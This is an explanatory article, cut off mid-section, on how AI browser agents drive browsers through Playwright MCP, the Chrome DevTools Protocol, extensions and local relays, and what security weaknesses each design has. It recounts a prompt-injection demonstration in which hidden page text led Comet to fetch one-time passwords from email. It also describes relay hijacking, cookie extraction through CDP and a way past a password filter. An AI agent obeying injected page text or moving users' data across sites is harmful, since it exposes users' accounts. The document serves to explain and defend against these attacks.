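# How AI agents control a real browser, and the security risks of relays and prompt injection

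## What a browser protects, and what changes when an AI agent uses it

A browser agent is an AI system that reads web pages and acts on them by clicking, typing and navigating. A person describes a task in ordinary language, such as comparing flights or filling in an expense form, and the agent carries it out. Several such products reached the public in 2025. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025), written by the founder of a company that runs a browser agent, dates the announcement of Perplexity's Comet, a browser with its own agent, to July of that year and the launch of OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas to October. Anthropic's Claude for Chrome is an extension that adds an agent to a person's existing browser. Google has since added an agent to Chrome itself. Its *Chrome Enterprise and Education release notes* (2026) list a feature named auto browse, available to some users from Chrome 144.

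Developers also build their own browser agents, commonly connecting the model to the browser in one of two ways. The first is an automation framework such as Playwright, Microsoft's open-source software for controlling browsers from a program. The second is an extension in the user's everyday browser, connected to the agent by a relay, which is a small local server that passes commands to the extension and results back to the agent. In both designs, the control channel is the whole path that commands and results travel between the agent and the browser.

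An agent in the user's everyday browser has access to the user's accounts. Browsers have elaborate protections for those accounts, but these are designed to stop hostile pages, on the assumption that only a human looks at all the pages together.

### Two tabs and the wall between them

Suppose a user has a mail service open in one tab and a shop in another. Both pages contain scripts, small programs that the site's server supplies and the browser runs. The browser can't detect whether the shop is dishonest or whether someone has inserted code into an honest shop's pages. It has to let the shop's script operate the shop's page while preventing it from accessing the user's mail.

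The browser tells the two apart by origin, which is the combination of scheme, host and port in a page's address. The scheme is the "http" or "https" at the front, the host is the server's name, and the port is a number that identifies one service on that server. Barth's internet standard, *The Web Origin Concept* (2011), treats two addresses as having the same origin only if all three parts match. A site's front page and a page deep in its folders therefore share an origin, but changing "http" to "https", adding "www" before the name or specifying an unusual port produces a different one. The scheme is included because an attacker who can tamper with the unencrypted version of a site could otherwise use it to gain access to the encrypted version.

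The same-origin policy is the browser rule that code from one origin may not read data belonging to another. The shop's script cannot read or alter the open inbox, nor can it fetch the inbox and read the reply. If the shop embeds the mail page in a frame (a page within the page), the user may see the mail there, but the shop's script still cannot read it. *Same Origin Policy*, a page from the web standards consortium W3C, says the policy is meant to let people visit untrusted sites without those sites interfering with their sessions on honest ones. It also warns that there is no single same-origin policy, because the details differ between browser functions.

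Two features of the rule matter for agents. First, it mostly restricts reading. Barth notes that browsers generally let a page send information to another origin, because blocking such requests would also block ordinary links. The shop's script can therefore send a request to the mail server even though it can't read the response, which is enough to do harm if the request changes a setting. This attack is called cross-site request forgery. Second, the browser doesn't isolate scripts from each other within an origin. Any script that gets into the mail page, whoever wrote it, has the full authority of the mail site.

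The mail tab is worth attacking because the user has already signed in. The web's basic protocol, HTTP, treats each request as unrelated to the one before, so sites need some way to recognise a returning visitor. MDN's *Using HTTP cookies*, part of a widely used reference for web developers, describes the usual method. The user sends a password, the server verifies it, and the reply includes a cookie, a small piece of data containing a session ID. The browser stores the cookie and attaches it to later requests to that site. The server looks up the ID and returns the user's inbox. The shop's cookie works the same way and may give access to a delivery address and a saved card. A logged-in session is the state, usually held in cookies, that lets a browser act as the user on a site without a new login.

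A thief who copies a session ID can pose as the user, so sites and browsers protect cookies in several ways. A server can mark a cookie so that scripts cannot read it. According to MDN, browsers also withhold cookies by default from many requests that other sites trigger, which limits the forgery just described. Google has begun to roll out Device Bound Session Credentials, which let a site tie a session to one device, making a stolen cookie much harder to use elsewhere. These are good measures against theft and forgery, but they do little about a program that operates the user's own browser. Such a program doesn't need to steal the cookie, because when it opens the mail site, the browser attaches the cookie as it would for the user.

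### Extensions, loopback addresses and WebSockets

An extension is a program that the user installs in the browser. Unlike the shop's script, which the browser confines to the shop's origin, an extension can run code inside pages from many origins if the user grants it permission. This code, called a content script, can read the page, fill in fields and press buttons. An extension with access to every site can run one content script in the mail tab and another in the shop tab, then pass what the first reads to the second. The same-origin policy does not prevent this, because the user has authorised the extension to work across sites.

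Many useful extensions, including password managers, depend on this, but it is a lot of power to connect to an AI model. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, urge particular caution about Claude for Chrome because, as an extension, it can inject JavaScript into web pages. If an extension takes commands from a program outside the browser, anyone who can send those commands can use the extension's powers.

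Those orders usually travel within one computer, through a loopback address. MDN's *Local network access* defines this as an address that only the device itself can reach. The standard example is 127.0.0.1, also known as localhost, which on every computer refers to that same computer. Other machines on the internet can't directly reach a relay that accepts connections only there. But the user's browser runs scripts written by strangers, so the shop's script can send a request to 127.0.0.1 from inside the computer.

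According to Google, Chrome 142 introduced a permission prompt that appears when a public website tries to reach the local network or a loopback address. Chrome 147 extended the prompt to WebSockets because local WebSocket connections are open to many of the same attacks, as Chromium's *Intent to Ship* (2026) explains. That announcement, from the open-source project behind Chrome, recorded no position on the change from the makers of the Firefox and Safari engines.

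A WebSocket is a lasting two-way connection that a program, an extension or a web page can open to a server. In ordinary web traffic, the server only replies to requests from the browser. This works poorly for a relay, which needs to deliver each command to the extension as soon as the agent issues it. *The WebSocket Protocol* (Fette and Melnikov, 2011) specifies how the connection begins. The client sends what looks like a normal web request, with a header requesting a switch of protocols. If the server accepts, it replies with status code 101, and either side can then send messages at any time.

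The security of this arrangement depends on the server far more than a newcomer would expect. With an ordinary cross-origin request, the browser enforces the same-origin policy by withholding the response from the script. With a WebSocket, the browser adds a header naming the origin of the script that opened the connection, and the server decides whether to accept it. Fette and Melnikov advise servers meant for particular sites to check that header. They also point out that a program outside a browser can put any origin in the header, and their standard doesn't specify how a server should authenticate clients. If a relay's developer never added a check, the relay will accept a connection from the shop's script just as it accepts one from the extension.

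### How a browser agent works

A language model takes in text, and often images, but produces only text, so a browser agent needs additional software to operate the browser. This software captures the current page and gives it to the model together with the user's task and some record of the steps so far. The model outputs an action in a fixed format, such as clicking a certain button. The software performs the action and captures the page again, and the cycle repeats until the agent finishes the task or stops without finishing it.

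The capture can be a screenshot or a text description. Vardanyan illustrates the text description with a form field labelled "Total Weight (kg)". The field takes up more than 100 lines of the page's source code, but only two entries in the accessibility tree, a simplified outline of the page that browsers maintain for screen readers. The entries are a heading and a text box, each with a reference number. To fill in the field, the model issues a "type" command with the text box's number, 39, and the text to enter. Models working from screenshots miss the tiny cells of a calendar, while the accessibility tree can leave out buttons that a site's developer never labelled. Vardanyan's agent uses both.

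This loop can move information from one origin to another, which the browser forbids every script to do. If a user asks the agent to find an order number in the mail and enter it in a shop's returns form, the agent reads the mail tab, and the number becomes part of the model's working text. A few steps later, the agent types it into the form. No browser rule has failed, since the user could have copied the number by hand. The agent is useful here because it can make this transfer, but what information moves and where it goes now depend on the model's judgement. In several of the agentic browsers that Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested, the same-origin policy was only as strong as the agent's resistance to deception.

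The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is a standard that lets an AI application call tools offered by a separate server program, so that each developer doesn't have to write a custom link between model and browser. The server supplies a list of its tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it takes. The application shows the list to the model, forwards the call the model chooses, and returns the result. Vardanyan describes two MCP servers for browsers, Microsoft's Playwright MCP and Chrome DevTools MCP, which gives access to Chrome's debugging functions.

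MCP doesn't change the loop, but it moves the reading and clicking into a separate program that any compatible application can use. That program is a sensible place to enforce limits, such as blocking certain sites regardless of the model's output. It also adds a component to the control channel, with its own connection to protect. MCP doesn't make page content more trustworthy, because tool calls return text from malicious and legitimate pages in the same way.

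### Seizing the channel and influencing the model

Prompt injection is text that the model follows as if it were the user's instruction, though it came from material the agent read. For a browser agent, that material is often a web page, so anyone who can put text on a page the agent visits can attempt an injection.

An attacker can misuse a browser agent by seizing the control channel or by influencing the model that uses it. As an example of the first, suppose a relay's developer omitted the check that Fette and Melnikov recommend. The user visits the malicious shop in a browser that has no loopback prompt, or clicks "Allow" when the prompt appears. The shop's script then opens a WebSocket to the relay and sends it commands to open the mail tab and return the text. The extension carries out these commands without a model reading anything or making any decision.

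Brave, which makes a rival browser, demonstrated the second way against Comet. Vardanyan recounts that Brave's security team hid instructions in a web page, either as white text on a white background or as comments in the page's source. When the user asked only for a summary of the page, Comet followed the hidden instructions and took actions on other sites, including fetching one-time passwords from the user's email. The attack didn't require breaking into anything, because Comet's own agent issued the commands through the channel its developers had built for it.

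Fixing one of these problems may not help with the other. The relay's developer can check the origin of each connection and require a secret that only the genuine agent has. That blocks the shop's script, but it would not have protected Comet's user, because there the genuine agent gave the orders. Training a model to ignore instructions in web pages might have protected Comet's user, but it doesn't protect the user of the open relay, because the shop's script never involves the model.

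Developers can be more confident in a repair to a relay than in a model's resistance to deception, because they can inspect the relay's code and confirm that it rejects unauthorised connections. A model's resistance is measured as a rate, and Vardanyan argues that even a 1% rate of vulnerability is too high for an agent with access to banking, email and company systems. He sells a competing approach, specialised agents with limits written in code, but his argument is hard to dispute for a tool that reads hundreds of pages a week.

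Some measures help in both cases because they limit what anyone can do through the browser. If the extension has no access to the mail site, neither the shop's script nor a deceived model can use it to read the mail. However, the agent can then no longer look up the order number.

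## How Playwright and the Chrome DevTools Protocol let an agent drive a browser

Suppose a user asks an agent for the price of a blue kettle at an online shop. The agent has to open the shop's site, search for the kettle and read the price. It can do this through Playwright MCP, a server that offers Playwright's functions to AI applications as tools. Playwright's developers list more than 70 of these tools, including `browser_navigate`, which opens an address, and `browser_type`, which enters text.

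To install the server, a developer adds a few lines to the AI application's settings. The application then starts the server as a separate program on the same computer and exchanges messages with it directly. A developer can also run the server on a local network port, but this could expose it to DNS rebinding. In this attack, an attacker changes the address a domain points to, so that the browser lets a page from that domain reach a local server as if they shared an origin.

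### From the tool call to the browser and back

The model first produces a tool call containing the name `browser_navigate` and the shop's address. The application forwards the call to the Playwright MCP server, which runs the matching Playwright function, and Playwright sends a command to the browser. For Chrome and its relatives, Playwright uses the Chrome DevTools Protocol, or CDP, the command language by which an outside program inspects and controls these browsers. In simplified form, the command to open the shop looks like this:

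```
{ "id": 12, "method": "Page.navigate", "params": { "url": "https://shop.example/" } }
```

The browser starts loading the page and replies with the same ID, so Playwright can match each reply to its command. It also sends events, which report what happens in the browser, such as a page finishing loading. Chrome's developer tools, the panel programmers open to inspect a page, use the same protocol. Whittington (2026), in *Headless Chromium & the Chrome DevTools Protocol*, counts more than 40 domains, or groups of related functions, in the protocol, with hundreds of commands and hundreds of events.

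When the page is ready, the server returns an accessibility snapshot, a text outline of the page based on the accessibility tree. A simple shop page might produce the following, in the format shown in Playwright's *Snapshots*:

```
- heading "Example Shop" [level=1] [ref=e3]
- searchbox "Search products" [ref=e5]
- button "Search" [ref=e6]
- link "Basket" [ref=e8]
```

Each line gives an element's role, its label and a reference that the model can use to point to it. To search for the kettle, the model calls `browser_type` with the target `e5`, the text "blue kettle" and an instruction to submit. Playwright finds the search box behind that reference and sends the text and a press of the Enter key to the browser. By default, the server then waits half a second for the page to settle before it takes another snapshot:

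```
- searchbox "Search products" [ref=e5]
- list [ref=e12]:
  - listitem [ref=e13]:
    - link "Blue kettle, 1.7 litres" [ref=e14]
    - text: £34.00
```

The model reads the price in this text and answers the user. The task took two tool calls, and the model never received a CDP message. Chrome DevTools MCP, which Google now calls Chrome DevTools for agents, works much the same way. Osmani explains in *Give your AI eyes* that the MCP server translates each tool call into CDP actions through Puppeteer, another browser automation library, and returns the results to the agent.

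References stay valid only until the page changes. If the model uses one that no longer exists, Playwright's tool fails and returns a message suggesting a new snapshot. Acting on an outdated reference can be worse than not acting. In Vardanyan's example, a "Cancel" button with the reference 10 disappears, and a "Delete" button then receives the same number. His agent adds a version number to every reference and refuses an action if the version is out of date.

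### Why the agent reads text, and what it costs

Playwright's developers prefer snapshots because a reference identifies one exact element, whereas a model working from a screenshot has to estimate where to click. Snapshots are text, so they also work with models that can't process images. The developers say snapshots also use fewer tokens, the small units of text or image data that models process and providers usually charge for.

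A snapshot of a complicated page can still use many tokens. Vardanyan gives the example of a 10,000-token snapshot and points out that standard setups with Playwright MCP or Chrome DevTools MCP keep every old snapshot in the conversation. After 20 actions, the snapshots would total 200,000 tokens, most of them describing pages that have since changed. This would add few tokens to the kettle search but many to a comparison of kettles across ten shops.

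Vardanyan's agent keeps only the latest snapshot and has a smaller model remove the parts that don't seem relevant. In his test, this cut the main model's input from about 10,000 tokens per step to between 500 and 1,000. The total cost fell by 57%, even though the agent made 34% more tool calls, partly to retrieve text that the smaller model had removed. These figures come from one company's test of its own product, so other agents may save more or less. Playwright MCP has simpler ways to save tokens, such as taking a snapshot of only part of the page or using `browser_find` to search the page for a word and return the matching lines with a little context.

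Snapshots don't suit some pages. Google Sheets, Figma and Canva draw much of their content on a canvas, a single area of the page whose contents don't appear in the snapshot as separate elements. Snapshots can also fail to show which element is on top, so an agent may try to click a button behind an open dialog. For such cases, Playwright's *Vision Mode* describes extra tools that click at coordinates. In one example, a gear icon has no label in the snapshot, so the model takes a screenshot, estimates the icon's position as (850, 45) and clicks there. It then takes another snapshot to check that the settings panel has opened.

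The choice also affects security, because the software around the model can check the label of an element picked from a snapshot but has much less to check when the model clicks at coordinates. Vardanyan suggests requiring explicit confirmation before clicks on labels such as "refund" or "delete". Such a rule protects against mistakes on honest sites better than against dishonest sites, because the site writes the labels and a dishonest shop can label its purchase button "Continue".

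An experimental feature called WebMCP also lets a page register its own tools for agents. Playwright MCP offers the current tab's tools to the model alongside Playwright MCP's own tools. Playwright's developers warn that the names, descriptions and results of the page's tools are untrusted input because the page supplies them.

### What CDP can do, and why the same-origin policy doesn't stop it

A program connected to a browser through the Chrome DevTools Protocol (CDP), called a client, can run JavaScript inside a page with the same access to the page's contents as the site's own scripts. It can also send mouse and keyboard input, which the page handles as if it came from the user.

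A client can also read cookies. React Native's *Storage Domain*, a reference for part of the protocol, describes the command `Storage.getCookies` as returning the browser's cookies for all sites. These include HttpOnly cookies, which a page's scripts can't read. Chromium's definition of the protocol has a field in each cookie record that marks them.

The protocol's network functions let a client read requests and responses, including headers and contents. Encryption between the browser and the site doesn't prevent this, because the browser has to decrypt the data to use it. A client can also intercept a request before it leaves the browser and supply its own response. Developers use this to test, for example, how a shop's page behaves when its payment service fails. A hostile client could use it to show the user a false price.

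The same-origin policy doesn't prevent this, because the browser applies it to code in web pages. A CDP client is outside the pages and has no origin to compare. The browser treats any script the client runs in the mail tab as part of the mail page, so the client can read the inbox and type its contents into the shop tab, as an extension with access to every site could.

This is a reasonable design for a debugging tool, since a programmer has to see everything in a page to find out why it doesn't work. It becomes dangerous when the client is hostile or acts on the decisions of a model that someone has manipulated. Gomez (2026), a security consultant who tests companies' defences by attacking them, concludes in *Return of the Cookie Monster* that a client can generally do everything the user could do in the browser.

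In Playwright MCP, the tools for managing cookies and replacing network responses are off until the developer enables them. The core tools are on by default, including `browser_evaluate`, which runs JavaScript in the page, and `browser_network_requests`, which lists the page's traffic.

The core set also includes `browser_run_code_unsafe`, which makes the optional settings much less protective than they look. This tool runs any JavaScript the model writes, executing it in the Playwright server, outside the web page. The code can use Playwright's other functions, including those for reading cookies, even if the developer never enabled the cookie tools. Playwright's developers call the tool "RCE-equivalent", meaning equivalent to remote code execution, the ability to run any code on someone else's computer.

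They advise developers to enable it only for trusted MCP clients, the AI applications that connect to the server. That advice seems to conflict with their own tool list, which includes it among the tools that are always enabled. Trusting the application also isn't enough, because prompt injection can mislead the model inside a trustworthy application. The application therefore needs to block this tool or ask the user before each use.

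### Which logins the agent inherits

How much harm an agent can do depends heavily on its browser profile, which is the cookies, settings and other data that a browser keeps for one user. An agent that opens an online shop in an empty profile can read the price of a kettle but can't order it on the user's account.

| How the agent gets a browser | Logins it starts with | What happens to new logins |
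|---|---|---|
| Fresh profile in memory | None, unless the developer loads a file of saved logins | They disappear when the browser closes |
| Saved profile (Playwright MCP's default) | Logins from earlier agent sessions in the same project | They stay on disk for the next session |
| Attachment through a debugging port | Logins in the profile of the browser that opened the port | They stay in that profile if it is a saved one |
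| Attachment by channel name | All logins in the user's running browser profile | They stay in the user's browser |

The fresh profile is the safest choice for a public page. If the agent needs one account, the developer can sign in once, save the cookies to a file and load that file into later sessions. The agent then has only that login, but the file needs to be protected like a password.

By default, Playwright MCP uses its own saved profile, so the agent doesn't start with the user's everyday logins. According to Playwright's *Profile & State*, the server creates a separate profile for each project, based on the developer's working folder. But the profile saves any logins added later. If the user signs in to the shop in March so that the agent can order a kettle, the agent may still have access to that account when it visits an unfamiliar site in June. Chrome DevTools MCP also uses its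 own profile by default and can create a temporary one instead.

With attachment, the agent joins a browser that is already running. One way to do this is through a debugging port, a numbered connection point, traditionally 9222, where the browser accepts CDP commands. The user or a program opens the port by starting the browser with a special option, and the agent connects to it. Attaching by channel name is easier. As Playwright's *Connecting to Browsers* explains, the user enables remote debugging on a settings page in Chrome or Edge, and the developer tells Playwright MCP only which version of the browser to look for, such as "chrome" or "msedge-beta".

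An agent attached to the user's everyday browser can use any account the user is signed in to, such as email or shopping. Playwright's extension mode, which connects through an extension and a relay, also reuses existing logins. This saves the user from logging in again with codes sent to a phone, but those accounts are no longer out of the agent's reach.

### Why Chrome restricted remote debugging

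For years, a program could start Chrome with a debugging port on the user's normal profile. Connecting to the port required neither a password nor the user's approval, so any program on the computer that could reach it could request the user's cookies.

*Changes to remote debugging switches to improve security* (Harris, 2025) explains that Google introduced App-Bound Encryption in 2024 to make it harder for other programs to decrypt Chrome's stored cookies. Account theft by that method fell substantially, but Google then saw more attackers using remote debugging to extract cookies that Chrome had already decrypted.

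From version 136, Chrome ignores the remote debugging startup options if they apply to the default data directory, which holds the user's normal profiles. A developer who wants a debugging port has to choose another directory. That directory has its own encryption key, so a thief who starts Chrome this way gets a browser without the user's cookies. For developers who need the old behaviour, Harris recommends Chrome for Testing, a separate version of the browser for automation.

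The rule still applies. JetBrains' *Javascript Debugger*, a support page for programmers, tells users that they need a separate directory, and Gomez describes the same restriction in August 2026. He also shows that malicious software already running on the computer can turn on CDP in an open browser without the startup options, so the rule makes theft harder but doesn't prevent it.

### How Chrome now asks for consent

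The restriction also affected honest developers who wanted an agent to work in their everyday browser. In December 2025, Google announced another way to connect. *Let your Coding Agent debug your browser session with Chrome DevTools MCP* (Chrome for Developers, 2025) gives the example of a fault on a page that requires a login, which the agent can now investigate in the developer's existing session. A developer can also select a failed network request in Chrome DevTools and ask the agent to find the cause.

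This kind of remote debugging is off by default, and the user has to enable it on a settings page. Each time Chrome DevTools MCP requests a new debugging session, Chrome shows a dialog, and the connection goes ahead only if the user clicks "Allow". During the session, a banner at the top of the window reads "Chrome is being controlled by automated test software".

The announcement named Chrome 145, which was then available only in an early test version. Google's later instructions, including Chrome for Developers' *Get started with Chrome DevTools for agents*, give Chrome 144 as the first version with the feature but describe the same consent procedure. The rule from Chrome 136 still applies, so a program that starts Chrome with a debugging port needs a separate directory, but a user can share the normal profile through the dialog.

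The two methods are easy to confuse because both can use port 9222 and both carry CDP commands. In *搞懂 Chrome Remote Debugging*, a Chinese-language guide, Will (2026) describes enabling the new feature and seeing Chrome report a server at that port. When he requested the address that normally returns the browser's version, he got a "404 Not Found" error. He found that Chrome was using a different procedure to set up the connection, though he had first suspected a mismatch between his versions of Chrome and CDP.

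The dialog improves on a port that accepts connections from any local program without the user's approval, because a thief's program can no longer rely on connecting this way unnoticed. But the user approves the connection before knowing which pages the agent will read or what it will do there. Google's announcement mentions no way to limit the permission to particular sites, so a user who clicks "Allow" for the kettle search may also give the agent access to the mail tab.

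In its introduction to Chrome DevTools MCP, which TypingMind reproduces, Google warns that connected AI applications can inspect and change any data in the browser, and advises users not to share sensitive information that they don't want those applications to have. That advice is difficult to follow for someone who attaches an agent to their everyday browser, because it is full of such information. The banner may remind the user to watch the agent, but it looks the same whether the agent is reading a price or forwarding an email.

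### Playwright's own warnings

Playwright MCP has settings that limit where an agent can go and what it can read. A developer can list the origins that the browser may contact or must avoid. According to NewReleases' *github microsoft/playwright-mcp v0.0.55*, a copy of the January 2026 release notes, the server now also blocks addresses that open local files and allows uploads only from the project's folders unless the developer removes the restriction.

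These limits help prevent accidents. An agent that misreads a task is less likely to upload a private document if the server rejects files outside the project. But Playwright's *Configuration* calls both the origin lists and the file restrictions "convenience defenses", and "not a security boundary". A security boundary is a barrier meant to stop someone who is deliberately trying to get past it. *Configuration* also warns that the origin lists don't affect redirects, in which a server answers a request by sending the browser to another address. A shop on the allowed list could therefore redirect the agent to a site that isn't on it.

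They apply the same warning to a setting that hides passwords from the model. The developer stores the password in a file, the model types a placeholder, and the server enters the real password in the page. If the password later appears as plain text in a tool's response, the server removes it. But the server looks only for matching text, so a password displayed with a space between each letter would probably get past the filter.

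Playwright's *Networking and Security* gave a much broader warning earlier, in November 2025: "Never use Playwright or Playwright MCP to browse untrusted web content." The developers explained that Playwright wasn't a secure sandbox, which would isolate harmful code from the rest of the computer, and that web content could escape the browser and run code on the user's machine. Taken literally, this warning rules out most uses of a browser agent, because even an honest shop's page can contain reviews from strangers and advertisements from other companies.

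Playwright's current introduction and configuration pages don't repeat that warning, but they also don't claim that browsing untrusted sites has become safe. The note about remote code execution describes another way for a malicious page to reach the computer, if it can get the model to use the tool. The change in wording is therefore weak evidence that the risk has changed, and a cautious developer has good reason to keep following the older advice where possible.

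Playwright's developers tell users to rely on permissions in the AI application for real isolation. The application can ask for approval before a tool runs. A copy of the project's documentation on Mintlify also recommends running the server in a container, which separates a program from most of the computer. A container can keep code that escapes the browser away from the user's files, but it doesn't protect an account the agent is already signed in to.

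## What a relay is and whom each part of it trusts

A relay is a local server between an agent and an extension in the user's browser. A Chrome extension can open a connection to another program but can't accept connections from other programs, so the agent and the extension both connect to the relay, which copies messages from one connection to the other.

People accept this extra machinery because it lets the agent use their existing browser. Suppose the user wants the agent to order the blue kettle, and the shop requires a code from the user's phone at every new login. An agent in a fresh profile gets stuck at that step, while one working through an extension starts in a session where the user has already entered the code. Playwright's developers suggest the extension for logins like this one, pages that depend on other installed extensions, and tabs that are already open, such as a half-completed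 order.

Chrome's remote debugging dialog also lets an agent use these logins, without a relay. But it gives the agent access to the whole profile, whereas an extension can restrict the agent to tabs the user has chosen. How well this restriction works depends on what each part of the relay trusts. Here, one part trusts another if its developers wrote it to act on the other's messages without further proof.

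### How Playwright's extension connects to a tab

Playwright's extension mode consists of the Playwright MCP server, a relay that starts with it, and an extension called Playwright MCP Bridge. A copy of Microsoft's relay code on Glama, a directory of MCP servers, shows how they connect, though newer releases may differ in detail.

When the relay starts, it generates a random identifier and adds it to the end of two paths, `/cdp/` for Playwright and `/extension/` for the extension. Microsoft used the plain paths `/cdp` and `/extension` in an earlier version, so anyone who found the relay's port could have worked out the rest of the address.

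The relay then tells the extension where to connect by starting the browser program with the address of a page inside the extension, `connect.html`. The page's address includes the relay's `/extension/` address and some details of the AI application. The extension opens a WebSocket to the relay and shows the user a page where they can pick a tab.

Meanwhile, the relay asks the extension to attach to a tab. In the extension, Microsoft's *relayConnection.ts* holds this request until the user has made a choice, then calls `chrome.debugger.attach`, the Chrome function that lets an extension send CDP commands to a tab. The extension returns the tab's details, and the relay reports to Playwright that a tab is ready, using an invented session name such as `pw-tab-1`.

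From then on, each command makes the same trip. To open the shop's basket, Playwright sends the relay something like this:

```
{ "id": 31, "sessionId": "pw-tab-1", "method": "Page.navigate",
  "params": { "url": "https://shop.example/basket" } }
```

The relay wraps the command in a message of its own, with its own number, and sends it to the extension:

```
{ "id": 7, "method": "forwardCDPCommand",
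  "params": { "method": "Page.navigate",
              "params": { "url": "https://shop.example/basket" } } }
```

The extension unwraps the command and passes it to `chrome.debugger.sendCommand`. Chrome runs it and returns a result, which the extension sends back under number 7. The relay matches that number to the pending request and sends the result to Playwright under number 31. Events follow the same path back to Playwright without a request, and the extension drops any that come from other tabs.

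Playwright is built to control a whole browser, so the relay has to imitate one with a single tab. The relay answers a few commands itself. For example, when Playwright requests the browser's version, the relay returns "Chrome/Extension-Bridge" without contacting Chrome. It forwards nearly everything else, and neither the relay nor the extension checks what a command is for.

Sharing only one tab therefore protects less than it appears to. If a user shares the shop tab but not the mail tab, whoever controls the shop tab can still reach the mail account. `Page.navigate` accepts any web address, so they can send the shop tab to the mail site, where the browser attaches the user's cookie as usual. Keeping the other tabs private does protect things that exist only in those tabs, such as an unsent draft.

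### What the random identifier proves

In this version of the code, the relay checks only the path of a new connection. If the path matches neither address, the relay closes the connection. It doesn't look at the Origin header.

An identifier of this type has about 5 × 10³⁶ possible values, so a script in the shop's page can't guess the relay's address even if it finds the port. The identifier works as a password, but it doesn't show which program is using it.

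Other programs on the computer can learn the extension's address more easily. The relay puts it in the command that starts the browser, and programs in the same user account can usually read each other's starting commands. Playwright's address uses the same identifier, so a program that learns the extension's address also has Playwright's.

The relay accepts only one connection from Playwright and one from the extension, so an intruder could take either place only while it was free. An intruder in Playwright's place could operate the tab. An intruder in the extension's place could not access the user's tabs, but it would receive everything the agent tried to type and could return a false page for the model to read.

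### The token that skips the approval dialog

By default, the user approves each connection to the extension. Microsoft's *Playwright MCP Chrome Extension* describes a way to skip this approval. The extension displays a token unique to the browser profile, and the user copies it into the MCP server's settings as `PLAYWRIGHT_MCP_EXTENSION_TOKEN`. The server can then connect without a dialog.

According to aj47 (2025), an outside contributor who wrote documentation for the feature, the extension's pages generate and check the token. The token therefore helps the extension decide which server to accept, but it doesn't help the relay decide which client to accept.

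The token is better proof of identity than the dialog because a program without the token can't imitate one that has it. The caller supplies the details of the AI application shown in the dialog, so a malicious program could use a familiar name, and a user who expects a request from that application would probably approve it.

The token lets an agent connect to the browser without asking the user, even while the user is asleep. The dialog prevents this because someone has to be there to respond, and that person can decline or choose a harmless tab. Microsoft's instructions give no expiry date for the token and have the user store it as plain text in a settings file, which developers may copy to other computers or share by accident. A malicious program on the user's computer can also connect without asking, just by reading that file.

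This trade-off is reasonable for automated tests. Each profile has its own token, so a developer can create a token for a profile that contains only test accounts and keep the dialog for everyday browsing. Using a token in a profile with email and banking accounts is much harder to justify.

### Playwriter's fixed port and origin checks

Playwriter, an independent open-source extension, is similar but uses different checks. Its relay always uses port 19988, and the user shares a tab by clicking the extension's icon in that tab. An AI application then controls the tab through a single tool that runs any Playwright code. Several agents can work in the browser at once, each in its own session, whereas Microsoft's relay rejects a second client.

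The relay's address is fixed and published, so the relay has to identify callers another way. Playwriter's page in the Chrome Web Store says the relay accepts connections only from the extension's origin, and that malicious websites can't connect because browsers don't let them fake the Origin header. That reasoning is sound for WebSockets.

But the relay also accepted ordinary web requests, which it protected less well. According to the release notes for Playwriter 0.0.63, the addresses that handled these requests relied on CORS, which lets a server tell the browser which other origins may read its responses. This blocked reading but not sending, consistent with Barth's account of the same-origin policy. A web page could make a simple POST request, which the browser sends without asking the server for permission, and the relay could act on it. One affected address, `/cli/execute`, could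 run commands, so an attacker could do damage without seeing the reply.

Playwriter 0.0.63 rejects requests that the browser labels as coming from another origin. It also requires POST requests to declare their content as JSON, which makes the browser ask the relay for permission before sending such a request from another origin. These changes block a route from web pages, but they don't identify programs outside the browser. The developers test that these programs can still connect, because legitimate agents connect the same way. Playwriter requires a token only if the user turns that option on, which the developers intend for remote access. Without a token, the relay can't distinguish the user's agent from any other program on the computer.

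### How OpenClaw removed its relay and built another

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and can instruct through chat apps. Its central program is called the Gateway. The project has shipped two generations of extension relay, with a gap between them, so many guides are out of date.

OpenClaw's *Chrome extension (browser relay)* (2026) describes the first generation of the relay, which used port 18792 by default. The user clicked a toolbar button on each tab to share it. The relay blocked web pages by origin and required a token from both the agent's side and the extension's side.

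The extension used HMAC, a method of computing a code from a message and a secret key, to derive a separate token for the relay's port, and sent that instead of the Gateway's own token. A program that intercepted the derived token could use the relay but couldn't recover the Gateway's token from it. But the extension kept the Gateway's token in its settings, so anyone who could read those settings had both.

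In March 2026, OpenClaw's *!refactor(browser): remove Chrome extension path and add MCP doctor migration* deleted the extension and its relay. It moved users to Chrome DevTools MCP, which uses Chrome's own consent dialog. Frulloni's guide for people who run the software, *OpenClaw Browser Relay*, lists the relay as removed in release 3.22.

OpenClaw now ships an extension relay again. Its documentation covers both methods, and *Multi-profile and existing-session attach* recommends the Chrome dialog only when the user is at the computer to approve it. Having to be at the computer is inconvenient when people message the agent from their phones, which may be one reason the developers brought the relay back.

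The new relay identifies its callers more carefully than the other local servers described here. The user first pairs the extension with OpenClaw, which gives both the same secret key. Users originally had to paste in a pairing string, but the software can now do this automatically on many computers. OpenClaw's *Browser control risks* explains that the relay must then prove its identity before the extension does, by sending a signed challenge. Otherwise, a malicious program that occupied the relay's port could pose as the relay and collect the extension's credentials.

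Once the extension has verified the challenge, it returns a proof that works once and only on that connection, so someone who copies it can't use it elsewhere. The key is never sent. However, a setting called `allowLegacyAuth`, on by default during a transition period, makes the relay accept older kinds of token too. Until the user turns it off, a program with an old token can skip the new procedure.

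The relay has become more secure, but it can also reach more tabs. OpenClaw at first limited the new extension to a group of tabs, and the user shared a tab by dragging it into the group and withdrew it by dragging it out. Users can now choose between "Selected tabs", which works the same way, and "All tabs", which covers every ordinary tab in the profile except those the user has paused. Neither option includes incognito windows or Chrome's internal pages. OpenClaw recommends "All tabs" for new connections to a personal browser. This is convenient, but better identification doesn't offset the risk of wider access, because a model deceived by a web page sends its commands through the genuine client.

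Users also have to trust whoever publishes the extension. OpenClaw's first extension wasn't in any store, so an independent developer unpacked it and published a version under the same name. That version's Chrome Web Store listing, *OpenClaw Browser Relay*, showed 20,000 users, compared with 10,000 for Microsoft's *Playwright MCP Bridge*. The store description gives no sign of bad intent, but the extension's users gave control of their tabs to a stranger who could change the code in an update. OpenClaw has since put an official extension in the store.

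### How Claude in Chrome connects to desktop tools

Anthropic now calls its extension Claude in Chrome. It works on its own in a side panel, and it also takes commands from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. When the two run on the same computer, they connect through native messaging rather than a local network port.

Native messaging lets a Chrome extension exchange messages with a program on the same computer, called the native messaging host. The host's installer adds a configuration file to a folder that Chrome reads. This file names the host and the extensions that may use it. When one of those extensions asks for the host by name, Chrome starts the host and passes messages through its standard input and output.

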